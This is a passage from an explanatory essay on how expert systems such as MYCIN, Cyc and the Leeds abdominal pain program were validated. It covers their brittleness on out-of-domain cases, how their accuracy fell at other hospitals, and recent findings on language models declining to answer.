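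The checker needs none of AALPS's knowledge about loading, and its result doesn't depend on how AALPS arrived at the plan. It would work just as well on plans from a neural network, which has no list of rules to tabulate. It would also catch an unbalanced plan from a planner that intended harm, as long as the planner couldn't tamper with the checker or the list of weights. It would not catch a plan that was harmful in some other way.

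A developer can also try to prove in advance that a system will never break its minimum requirement. Rushby illustrates this with a toy expert system that packs groceries. In his version, a bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones, and it may break at 30 pounds. The shop sells six kinds of item, so there are about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders of up to 100 items, far too many to test. Instead, the developer can start from an empty bag, which is safe, and try to prove that no rule can make a safe bag unsafe. Large items weigh at most 4 pounds and medium ones at most 2, so a full bag of either weighs at most 24 pounds. But small items can also weigh 2 pounds, so a full bag of them can weigh 48. The proof therefore fails for small items, which shows that the rule for packing them needs a weight limit.

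### Testing against a simulator

For some tasks, developers can also measure desired competency without a panel of experts. Rushby gives the example of diagnosing a faulty electrical circuit. Engineers can calculate the symptoms of a given fault, but working backward from symptoms to faults is slow because a circuit of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faulty parts and 161,700 possible sets of three. An expert system might find the fault quickly with rules of thumb. To test it, the developer puts a fault into a simulated circuit, gives the expert system the resulting symptoms, and compares its diagnosis with the fault. A computer can repeat this thousands of times, which makes it practical to show that a miss rate is very low. The result applies only to faults that the simulator includes.

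An accurate model can also help in writing the rules. Rushby describes Pearce's comparison of two expert systems for diagnosing a satellite's electrical power system. Engineers wrote one system's 110 rules by hand, and a program generated the other's 75 rules from a model of the electrical system. A rule checker found seven problems in the handwritten rules and none in the generated ones. On 14 simulated failures, the handwritten system diagnosed 10 correctly and the generated one diagnosed all 14. The generated system also took half as long to develop. However, 14 correct diagnoses out of 14 are still compatible with a miss rate as high as 19%.

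Most of medicine has no such simulator. For those areas, Rushby suggests using a simple formula to pick out suspicious answers. Psychologists had found that a weighted sum of a few facts often predicts outcomes better than experts do. In one study of university students' grades, experts' predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the real grades, while a formula that weighted each fact equally reached 0.60. A developer could run many cases through both the expert system and such a formula, and send a specialist mainly the cases where they disagree. This would save the specialist a lot of time but could miss mistakes that the system and the formula share.

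### What developers did

Most developers did much less than this. Rushby quotes the researchers Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle. Nobody required verification and validation of expert systems, because nobody knew how to do it. Nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody had done it because nobody required it.

A team from IBM and NASA later surveyed the field while preparing for the planned space station Freedom. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, by Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, reports 70 responses, 93% from developers, in a study that covered 60 projects. About three-quarters of the systems were for diagnosis, and a similar share were in aerospace. Fifty-two percent had no documented requirements. Sixty-three percent of respondents had trouble determining how much of the system their tests had exercised. In interviews, many developers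 who said they chose test cases to cover the whole knowledge base had not measured whether they did, and none appeared to have tested how rules interacted.

Seventy-nine percent of respondents had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the human expert. But 75% estimated that it was less accurate than expected, and 62% that it was less accurate than the expert. These figures are respondents' impressions, and 30% of the systems were prototypes, though the distinction wasn't always clear. One respondent had "just a prototype but we have many users". In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, a later paper from the same effort, French, Culbert and Hamilton say they couldn't tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations too high. Of the respondents who gave an opinion, 96% also thought their system was at least as reliable as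 typical conventional software. Without a written statement of what counted as a failure, it would have been hard to show that they were wrong.

The technology was only part of what made expert systems hard to validate. Kelley and colleagues examined the space station programme's 50 distinct requirements for verifying and validating ordinary software, and judged that 34 could apply to expert systems with little change. The other 16 were unusually difficult or impossible to meet, five of them because they relied on detailed system requirements, which expert system projects often hadn't written.

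The team then used Rushby's distinctions to try to change practice, teaching NASA's developers and working with two projects. One was a program that helped flight controllers monitor the space shuttle's electrical systems. Its developers had been running it on about ten special cases and considered testing finished if it passed them all. With the team's help they drafted a requirements document, but formal testing had not begun when the collaboration ended, and they don't seem to have followed the plan as well as the team had hoped. The other project was to assess prototypes for the space station's control centre against minimum requirements. No prototype reached that stage, mainly because the station's design had changed too much. French and colleagues called their results "moderately successful at best" and noted that nobody could enforce the approach after they left. Neither project showed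 whether minimum requirements would have caught dangerous failures.

### Which tasks have a checkable minimum

A minimum requirement is useful if people can recognise a disastrous output before anyone acts on it, even when they don't know the right answer. Rushby thought this was most likely in design and optimisation tasks like load planning, where it is much easier to check that a solution is acceptable than to find the best one.

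Classification is harder to check because everything known about telling, say, friendly aircraft from hostile ones is already in the system's rules, leaving nothing independent to compare its answer with. Developers can still rule out particular disasters. Rushby suggests a rule that an aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked on to you is hostile, whatever the other evidence. He also repeats a claim that British ships' radar in the Falklands War did not classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their signature marked them as belonging to an ally, France. A safety rule protects only against disasters that somebody has foreseen, and people can state it wrongly. In a 1992 report for the US Air Force, *Verification and Validation of AI Software*, Riemenschneider, Linden and colleagues warn that stated requirements are usually as likely to be wrong as the software.

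Restricting a system's task makes a good minimum requirement easier to write, because people have fewer kinds of disaster to anticipate. AALPS produces only loading plans, and calculating the centre of gravity is enough to catch one of the worst failures, an unbalanced load. A system that also gave medical and legal advice would need separate requirements for each, and a formal limit on the topics a language model may discuss is much harder to write than a limit on a centre of gravity. But the system's knowledge doesn't have to be narrow. If a planner could produce only loading plans, knowing a lot about medicine would make its unbalanced plans no more likely to pass the check.

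A system can meet a minimum requirement and still be useless. For example, a load plan that leaves the aircraft empty balances it perfectly but moves no cargo. This matters little for AALPS, because the crew can reject a bad plan and ask for another while the aircraft is on the ground. A doctor treating meningitis has no equally safe option, since needless drugs and a missed infection can both harm the patient. A checker can do much more for safety when users can reject the system's answer without causing harm.

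## What happened when cases fell outside the domain

Rule checks and minimum requirements guard against mistakes that someone anticipated. An out-of-domain case is one the builders did not prepare for, such as a patient whose disease is missing from the program's list. An expert system given such a case usually still produced advice, in the same form as always.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that most expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned. He had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, and in this paper he used MYCIN as his main example.

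### How an unfamiliar case gets an ordinary answer

A program can reason only about things its builders gave it a way to represent. According to McCarthy, MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It collected many facts about the current patient but could not compare one patient with another. It also had no way to represent a disease outside its rules, so it could never conclude that a patient had one.

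The doctor then has to describe the patient in the program's vocabulary, and MYCIN sometimes refused what the doctor entered. Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia, was understood only after the team had finished MYCIN, and McCarthy reports that the program answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response". This refusal is useful, but only an unknown word triggers it. A doctor who hasn't yet identified the bacterium, which is the usual reason for consulting MYCIN, would report a fever and a high white cell count in words the program accepts, and the consultation would continue.

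Next, the engine weighs the evidence for the organisms on its list. MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.2 or lower, partly because, as *Major Lessons from This Work* explains, a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease. This threshold gives some protection, but weak evidence can add up and exceed it. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Two rules of 0.1 therefore give 0.19, just below the threshold, but three give 0.27 and ten give 0.65. An infection missing from the list may share many symptoms with those on it, and enough shared symptoms will push a listed organism's certainty above 0.2. The team warned that if too many rules applied at once, small pieces of evidence would eventually push every hypothesis up to 0.99.

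The problem is easier to calculate in a program that uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose the program lists three diseases and starts by treating them as equally likely. It calculates the probability of this patient's findings under each disease and gets 0.002 for the first and 0.0002 for each of the other two. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so the probability of the first disease is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0002 + 0.0002) = 83%.

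Suppose a typical patient with the first disease has findings with a probability of 0.2 under that disease and 0.02 under each of the others. The program reports 83% for that patient too.

| Disease | Odd patient: probability of findings | Odd patient: program's report | Typical patient: probability of findings | Typical patient: program's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.002 | 83% | 0.2 | 83% |
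| Second | 0.0002 | 8% | 0.02 | 8% |
| Third | 0.0002 | 8% | 0.02 | 8% |

The first disease explains the odd patient's findings a hundred times worse than it explains the typical patient's, but dividing to make the three probabilities add up to 100% removes that difference. The division assumes that the patient has one of the three diseases. The 83% is meaningless if the patient actually has a fourth, and nothing the doctor sees would suggest a fourth disease.

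An obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list, but the program's answer then depends almost entirely on how often unlisted diseases cause a particular set of findings, and nobody has data on that. For example, the program might give "something else" a starting probability of 10% and each listed disease 30%. If unlisted diseases produce findings like these with a probability of 0.02, "something else" comes out at 74% and the first disease at 22%. If that probability is only 0.0002, the first disease is back at 81%.

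The program could instead raise an alarm whenever every listed disease explains the findings badly, but it is hard to decide what counts as badly. If a doctor enters 20 independent findings, each with a 70% chance of appearing in a patient with the disease, the probability of all 20 appearing is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. That is lower than the odd patient's 0.002, although this case is unusual only in its detail. A sensible alarm has to compare the patient with typical cases described in equal detail, so the program needs a description of typical cases.

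### Cholera and amniotic fluid

McCarthy described the best-known failure of this sort. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that this would kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that MYCIN could not represent two processes happening at the same time. While the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, the damaged intestines are losing fluid, and the loss can be fatal. MYCIN also didn't predict the effects of its own treatments, so a doctor could not ask what would happen if the patient received penicillin. In most cases this did no harm, because the specialists who supplied the rules had considered the drugs' effects when choosing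 which to recommend. McCarthy thought MYCIN could do without such predictions only because its domain was so narrow.

A simplification that is safe inside the domain can therefore be deadly just outside it, and nothing in MYCIN marked where the simplification stopped being safe. The program accepted the name of the cholera bacterium and chose a drug that would work against it, so a check for unfamiliar organisms would have found nothing wrong. The team had tested MYCIN on blood infections and meningitis, in which killing the bacteria is a much larger part of the treatment than in cholera.

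McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from the amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus in the womb. MYCIN accepted this. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes McCarthy's entry as malicious, but adds that people without medical training, including one of the chapter's two authors, had found similar errors through ignorance. The team wrote that "we know of no safeguards against malice or ignorance". MYCIN worked well enough if its users cooperated and checked that their entries made medical sense.

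The team had already dealt with a closely related problem. MYCIN could waste time reasoning about pregnancy when the patient was a man, so the builders added a rule that male patients are not pregnant. Anyone who understands why that rule is true also understands why a man has no amniotic fluid, but MYCIN had only the rule, which covered only pregnancy. The builders would have had to think of amniotic fluid separately.

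MYCIN's way of coping with bad data may have worsened its performance on unusual cases. The team relied on redundancy. Several overlapping pieces of evidence usually bore on each conclusion, so one faulty laboratory reading would have little effect on the total. This works well when the odd reading is a mistake, but in a patient with an unlisted disease, the one finding that doesn't fit may be the only clue, and the other findings could outweigh it. The team recognised that redundancy could compensate for errors in the data and the rules, but that an unsuitable set of concepts was harder to fix. They also admitted that builders are always tempted to add more rules before they rethink the concepts, and so are slow to discover that the concepts are at fault.

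Neither example involved a real patient. The examples show that MYCIN could fail in these ways, but not how often it would have done so in use.

McCarthy himself answered the cholera example by noting that a physician would presumably know the patient's diarrhoea needed treatment. He asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own microcomputers, and they disagreed. Some would have accepted it if somebody kept the knowledge base up to date. Others thought MYCIN wasn't close to usable outside experiments, because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots.

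In the lecture's question session, printed at the end of *Common Sense Reasoning*, an audience member argued that the patient's safety depends on the program, the physician and the patient, and that at least two of the three need common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it too.

Most doctors are well placed to catch a program's mistake about cholera, since they know that the disease kills by dehydration. But doctors consult a program like MYCIN about matters outside their specialty, where a wrong answer is harder to spot. The physician is a real safeguard, though a weaker one against mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

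### The car with measles

The most repeated story about brittleness probably never happened. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that mistook the reddish spots on an old car for measles. Lenat gave a fuller version in his 2019 lecture slides, *The Promise and Limitations of AI*. In it, the program establishes that the body has spots, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere, then concludes with 92.71% confidence that the patient has measles. Neither version names a program or describes an actual run. Lenat had made a similar joke in a mid-1980s talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, that MYCIN, if asked to help treat a broken bicycle, would name the kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely had.

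The car is a good illustration because each question has a truthful answer in the program's own words. A car has a body and a trunk, and rust is reddish. The program has no question about whether the patient is alive. But the story makes the failure look easier to catch than it is. Nobody would treat a car for measles, whereas a person with a rash that the program doesn't cover could plausibly have measles, so wrong advice would look as sensible as correct advice.

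Lenat and Feigenbaum used the car example to support their Breadth Hypothesis, that coping with surprises takes general knowledge as well as specialised knowledge. They described an expert system as operating on a high plateau of competence and falling off steeply at the edge. People fall too, they wrote, but their plateau is wider and the fall more gradual, because they have more general knowledge to draw on. An engineer who meets an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then experience with the same company's other products, then an analogy with leaks and blockages in water pipes. If all that fails, the engineer can try switching the device off and on again or hitting it.

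Another of their examples, closer to the ordinary work of an expert system, is a program that schedules machines in a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program would contain no description of a base plate, because the experts who advised its builders never needed one. Leaving it out would make the program efficient in normal use but unable to adapt to the damage.

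Lenat and Feigenbaum had less evidence for their Breadth Hypothesis, that a program needs broad knowledge to handle unexpected situations, than for their Knowledge Principle. They said they would have called it the Breadth Principle if they had had as much hard evidence for it. Part of their evidence came from programs for understanding English. To tell whether "the box is in the pen" refers to a writing instrument or an enclosure, a program has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens. Researchers could supply the facts needed for one passage, but the next page would require more. The rest of the evidence came from AM and Eurisko, two of Lenat's programs for making discoveries. AM began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb and produced hundreds of surprises. Both programs eventually stalled, which Lenat blamed on how little knowledge they had started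 with.

This evidence shows that programs failed when cases went beyond their knowledge, but not that a program with much broader knowledge would handle unexpected cases well. The only way to test that was to build such a program.

### What Cyc was meant to fix

Lenat began that attempt in 1984. Cyc is a knowledge base of common sense, written by hand in a form that a computer can reason with. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that it would need under a million frames (structured descriptions of single concepts), which would take about a decade, two hundred person-years of work and $50 million. One of their calculations multiplied the 30,000 articles in a desk encyclopedia by 30 frames each. The team was less interested in what the articles stated than in what their writers assumed readers already knew. For example, someone who reads that Wellington was sad to hear of Napoleon's death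 can tell that Wellington outlived him, but only by knowing that people live for one continuous stretch of time and can't be sad after it ends.

In his talk, Lenat explained how such knowledge might make a medical program less brittle. A program might contain the rule that a patient has a condition if the patient says yes when a doctor asks about it. The rule fails when a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family. Builders would normally wait for a wrong diagnosis, trace it to the rule and add an exception. If the program also contained the facts that asking a question is a form of communication, and that communication works only when each side understands the other and wants to be understood, it could look for failures in advance by supposing each condition to be false. Lenat's small example automatically produced about half a dozen possible failures, including that the patient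 lied, the doctor misunderstood, or the person asking wasn't a doctor.

This is better than waiting for errors, but a program that can list the ways a rule might fail must still work out whether any of them applies to the current patient. A long list of remote possibilities would be little help.

McCarthy doubted that if-then rules could express common sense. The fact that colliding objects often make a noise can help a person make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why there was or wasn't one. It also helps a person infer that a dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A rule in a program like MYCIN captures such a fact for only one of those purposes. If McCarthy was right, builders could not have fixed brittleness just by adding more rules of the same kind. Cyc's builders did move to more expressive forms of logic.

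According to Lenat's slides, Cyc had taken 35 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million by 2019, ten times the labour and four times the money estimated in 1987. It held about 24.5 million rules, and the company behind it had begun selling applications. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one that flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc used its general knowledge to infer that they knew each other.

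Lenat also reported on a project for the Cleveland Clinic, in which Cyc selected groups of patients for clinical research. His team had to add about 120,000 rules, more than 250 times as many as MYCIN ever had. He said Cyc already had 99.5% of the necessary knowledge, but 120,000 is 0.5% of 24.5 million, so he seems to have counted everything in Cyc as necessary. More informatively, about 95% of the knowledge Cyc used to answer a typical question predated the project, so Cyc was evidently reusing general knowledge on a specialised job. Neither application tested what Cyc would do with a case outside both its general and its specialised knowledge, which is the test that bears on the Breadth Hypothesis.

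### Four programs and 105 difficult patients

Better measurements came from medicine, though on a slightly different question. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested four commercial programs for internal medicine: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (a descendant of INTERNIST-1). All four covered far more diseases than MYCIN. Ten expert clinicians summarized the cases of 105 real patients who had been hard to diagnose, and each program ranked possible diagnoses for each patient.

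The weakest program gave the correct diagnosis for 52% of the 105 patients, and the strongest for 71%. On average, only 19% to 37% of a program's suggested diagnoses were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per patient that the experts hadn't thought of and agreed were relevant. Berner and colleagues concluded that physicians should use the programs only if they could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. In the accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Kassirer (1994) gave the programs a C.

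These overall scores mix two reasons for failure. A program that chooses from a fixed list can't name a disease that isn't on it, so its overall score is the share of patients whose disease is on the list multiplied by its success rate with those patients. A score of 52% could mean that the list covers every patient's disease and the program identifies about half of them. It could also mean that the list covers 70% of them and the program identifies about three-quarters of those (0.70 × 0.74 = 0.52). Builders in the first situation need to improve the program's reasoning about listed diseases, but in the second that would not help the 30% of patients whose diseases are outside the domain.

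In a follow-up on the same 105 patients, *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) scored separately whether each program's knowledge base contained the patient's disease and whether the disease appeared in its list of suggestions. For safety, it would also be useful to measure how a program's output differed when its knowledge base lacked the disease. If its suggestions looked just as confident for those patients, a doctor would have no reason to distrust them.

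In the study, someone also had to translate each case into the vocabulary that the program's developer provided, so any finding without a matching term could be lost or distorted before the program began. As in MYCIN's meningitis study, the scores come from patients chosen because their cases were difficult, not from a typical practice.

### Teaching programs what they know

Some of MYCIN's builders tried to give a program a description of its own knowledge. Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* describes this work on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts correct and extend a knowledge base like MYCIN's. One aim was to let a program "know what it knows".

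TEIRESIAS did this with rule models. It grouped rules that reached the same sort of conclusion and recorded what they had in common, such as which facts they usually mentioned and which facts tended to appear together. Davis and Buchanan give an example with the medical terms replaced by financial ones. An expert enters a new rule that a client in the 50% tax bracket who follows the market carefully should probably invest in high technology. TEIRESIAS compares it with the model of existing rules about where to invest. Most of the rules that mention tax bracket and attention to the market also mention the client's investment experience, so TEIRESIAS points out the omission and offers to add a condition that the client has moderate experience. It picks "moderate" because that describes the client whose case the expert is using to correct the program.

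This is a clever way to catch a forgotten condition, and TEIRESIAS updated its models whenever the rules changed. But it compares new rules with old ones, so it doesn't check whether a new patient resembles earlier patients. TEIRESIAS has no rule model for a disease that no rule mentions, so it can't detect that the disease is missing. The process also starts only after an expert has run a case and seen that the answer is wrong, and an expert system in use often has no such expert. The models might also reinforce old habits, because a rule for an unusual situation should look different from existing rules.

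CENTAUR came closer to recognising unfamiliar patients. Like PUFF, it interpreted lung tests, but its knowledge included a prototype describing the typical features of each lung disease. A program can compare the whole patient with each prototype. In the example of the three diseases, this comparison could show that the odd patient looks nothing like a typical patient with the first disease, a fact lost in the division in Bayes' theorem. A poor fit with every prototype is grounds for a warning.

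Prototypes can't help when an unlisted disease produces the same typical features as a listed one. They also wouldn't have helped with McCarthy's cholera patient, whose infection MYCIN accepted without difficulty, because the program had no concept of fluid loss and a prototype made only from MYCIN's concepts would have lacked it too.

### Declining to answer

Researchers now study the same problem as out-of-domain detection (recognising that an input is unlike those a system can handle) and abstention (declining to answer it). The simplest method is to abstain whenever the system's confidence is low. This fails on the odd patient above, because a program that abstains below 80% confidence would still report its conclusion at 83%.

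Many neural networks that sort inputs into categories have the same weakness for the same reason. Such a network computes a score for each category and turns the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2.3, 0 and 0 produce values in the ratio 10 to 1 to 1, which gives the first category a confidence of 83%. Scores of −7.7, −10 and −10 produce the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. The formula therefore discards any sign that every category suits the input badly. Better detectors use other measures, such as the raw scores or how far the input lies from the training examples.

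Out-of-domain cases are often rare, so even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients are out-of-domain, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will flag 18 of the 20 and 49 of the remaining 980. Only 27% of its warnings will be correct, so doctors may learn to ignore them, and it will still miss two out-of-domain patients. A more sensitive detector would catch more of those patients but raise more false alarms. Abstention also helps only when someone else can take over the case, and a patient with suspected meningitis can't wait long.

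General-purpose language models have no fixed list of answers, and their training covers far more than any expert system's rules, so they would not mistake a rusty car for a child with measles. But like expert systems, they can give a fluent, ordinary-looking answer when they don't have the knowledge to support it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the time.

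| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model answered correctly two percentage points less often but made about two-thirds fewer errors, which is a very good tradeoff. Still, when it answered, it was wrong slightly more than half the time (26 out of 48). Both models are more than a year old, so these figures show how much abstaining more often can reduce errors, not how well the best current models perform.

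OpenAI attributes the older behaviour to the fact that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A developer can set the penalty to match the harm a wrong answer would do. The MYCIN evaluations had no such penalty, and no prescriber in them could decline a case.

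More capable models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing information. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining. Training models to reason had greatly improved their mathematics, but it made them worse at abstaining by 24% on average, even on mathematical and scientific questions. For each of these questions, somebody already knew that a model should abstain. A developer can't collect such test questions for gaps that nobody has noticed, like the missing concept of fluid loss in MYCIN.

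## Whether test results held at other hospitals

A program can be used outside the domain its builders tested even when its job stays the same. At another hospital, the disease and the program's questions are the same, but the patients, the doctors and what the doctors mean by a word may differ. The best-documented example is a program for acute abdominal pain that the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues developed in Leeds, England.

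### The trial in Leeds

Acute abdominal pain is pain that began within the past week and is still unexplained. The surgeon has to decide whether to operate. An inflamed appendix can burst if the surgeon waits, but operating too readily means removing healthy ones. The Leeds program used Bayes' theorem to divide the probability among six diseases, including appendicitis, and a seventh category, "non-specific" pain, which usually goes away without doctors finding a serious cause.

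The group prepared the program carefully, as Hasman describes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. They took its probabilities from records of real patients, and found that it did significantly worse with doctors' estimates instead. They also checked whether different doctors recorded the same finding the same way, dropped the items that doctors interpreted very differently, and defined the rest precisely.

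Researchers tested a diagnostic program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary at Leeds during 1971 and published the results the next year. They entered the facts that the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, had collected on first seeing each patient. They kept the program's answer from the surgical team so that it couldn't influence treatment. Surgery then established the correct diagnosis for most patients. The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 279 patients (91.8%), compared with 242 (79.6%) for the most senior doctor on each case.

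This was a stronger test than any of MYCIN's. The group tried to include every eligible patient, and they usually checked diagnoses against something firmer than expert opinion. They counted the program as wrong for eight patients whose conditions were not on its list. The senior doctors also had an advantage because they often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. But all 304 patients came from one surgical unit, in the hospital where the group had built the program.

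### Results elsewhere

*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) covers 32 studies of the accuracy of such programs and scoring systems. The table shows six of the tests of the Leeds program.

| Year published | Who tested it, and where | Appendicitis cases found | Other patients correctly cleared of appendicitis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
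| 1972 | Developers, in Leeds | 84 of 85 (99%) | 208 of 217 (96%) |
| 1976 | Developers, elsewhere | 31 of 34 (91%) | 69 of 70 (99%) |
| 1980 | Developers, elsewhere | 83 of 102 (81%) | 164 of 211 (78%) |
| 1987 | Other researchers, elsewhere | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 1992 | Other researchers, elsewhere | 82 of 130 (63%) | 1,757 of 1,855 (95%) |
| 1993 | Other researchers, elsewhere | 111 of 211 (53%) | 938 of 1,043 (90%) |

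Liu and colleagues compared tests using the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a tool diagnoses appendicitis in a patient who has it, divided by the odds that it does so in a patient who doesn't. The ratio is (84/1) / (9/208), or about 1,941, for the 1972 trial and (82/48) / (98/1,757), or about 31, for the 1992 test.

Across all the tools, the ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the centre where developers built the tool as in tests at other centres. It was about three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when outsiders did. These two effects are hard to separate because developers ran every test at the original centres, and Liu and colleagues examined one factor at a time. The lower ratio at other centres may come partly from developers' optimism about their own tools and partly from real differences between hospitals.

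A similar program, also based on Bayes' theorem, did badly in Scotland. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared it and an amended version with doctors on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. The original program was 48% to 59% accurate and the amended version 56% to 62%, while the doctors were 65% accurate.

### How a correct probability becomes wrong

Appendicitis accounted for 28% of the patients in the 1972 trial but only 6% in the 1992 test, whose patients came through an accident and emergency department. To see what such a change does, suppose a program considers only tenderness in a certain spot, which Leeds doctors record in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of other patients.

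Of 1,000 patients in Leeds, 280 have appendicitis. The finding is present in 168 of them and in 72 of the other 720. A patient with the finding therefore has a 168 / (168 + 72) = 70% probability of appendicitis, which is the figure the program reports.

At the other hospital, only 60 patients in 1,000 have appendicitis. The finding is present in 36 of them and in 94 of the other 940, so the true probability that a patient with the finding has appendicitis is 36 / (36 + 94) = 28%. The program still reports 70% because its stored figures describe Leeds. If surgeons operated on everyone with the finding, 30% of the operations would be unnecessary in Leeds and 72% at the other hospital.

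Suppose the other hospital's doctors also use the word "tenderness" more loosely, recording it in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 40% of the rest. The program would output 70% in all four situations below.

| How doctors record the finding | True probability if 28% have appendicitis | True probability if 6% have appendicitis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in Leeds | 70% | 28% |
| More loosely | 44% | 11% |

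A hospital can correct for a different disease frequency by changing one stored number. A difference in what doctors mean by a term is harder to fix, because the forms look the same and nobody may notice it. Both problems arose when the Leeds program moved to other hospitals. According to Hasman, hospitals' referral policies could alter the disease frequencies, and doctors in different places interpreted terms differently, which could make the program dangerous to use. The program needed much extra work, including training the doctors, before it worked as well as it could.

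It's unclear how much each cause contributed, but disease frequency alone can't explain the falling detection rates in the earlier table. When a disease is rarer, more of the program's alarms are false, but it doesn't miss a larger share of the cases. In the example, 60% of patients with appendicitis have the finding at both hospitals if the doctors record it in the same way. Liu and colleagues also found no association between a tool's accuracy and how common appendicitis was. The program's drop from finding 99% of cases to 53% must have had some other cause, such as different recording habits, a different mix of mild and severe cases, or luck and optimism in the early tests.

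Disease frequencies can also vary within one hospital. In British figures cited by Liu and colleagues, appendicitis accounted for 26% of acute abdominal pain in patients sent directly to a surgical ward and 19% in those admitted through an emergency department. Perforated ulcers have become much rarer since the 1950s. A program that stays at one hospital and keeps using the same frequencies can therefore gradually end up working outside its domain.

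Someone also has to decide which patients the program is for. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) covered 1,537 patients who came to the Leeds emergency department with apparent acute abdominal pain. For 341 of them (22%), the pain had lasted more than a week, came from some other identifiable condition, or had gone by the time they arrived. The researchers excluded these patients before running the program, which a busy doctor might fail to do.

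### Sea trials with the US Navy

With de Dombal's help, the US Navy adapted the program for submarines. The patients were now submarine crews, and the users were hospital corpsmen, medical staff with no doctor on board to consult. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Osborne, 1983) reports on the first 15 months of a trial involving 103 submarines.

The Navy recognised that the adapted program needed its own validation, but corpsmen sent in only 30 cases. Osborne estimated that this was 10% to 20% of the total, and that at this rate the planned five-year trial would end with far too few cases. The corpsmen disliked the paperwork and worried about how the Navy would use the data.

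Four of the 26 fully documented patients had a condition outside the program's six categories. In each case the program gave one of the six a probability of more than 95%, so the overconfidence that a fixed list of answers can produce did occur with real patients. One of the four had a bleeding ulcer, which the program classed as non-specific pain. The corpsman also thought the abdomen seemed harmless, but he knew that vomiting blood was serious and recommended evacuation. The patient needed several units of blood ashore. The corpsman's general medical knowledge led him to recognize a danger the program had missed, though one case can't show how often that would happen.

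### The effect on doctors

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) reported the largest trial in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*. It covered 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals and compared a period before the program arrived with a period after. By then the program's probabilities came from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where the researchers could check it, far below the 91.8% in Leeds. Doctors often skipped the computer when the diagnosis was obvious, but including those cases raised the figure only to just over 70%. Adams and colleagues thought the lower accuracy understandable because the doctors in their trial were more junior than the registrars who took part in Leeds. The program depends on what a doctor notices and writes down, so a less experienced doctor can make it less accurate.

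Patients nevertheless seem to have done better. The first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis 65.3% of the time, up from 45.6%. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but the drop could easily have been due to chance.

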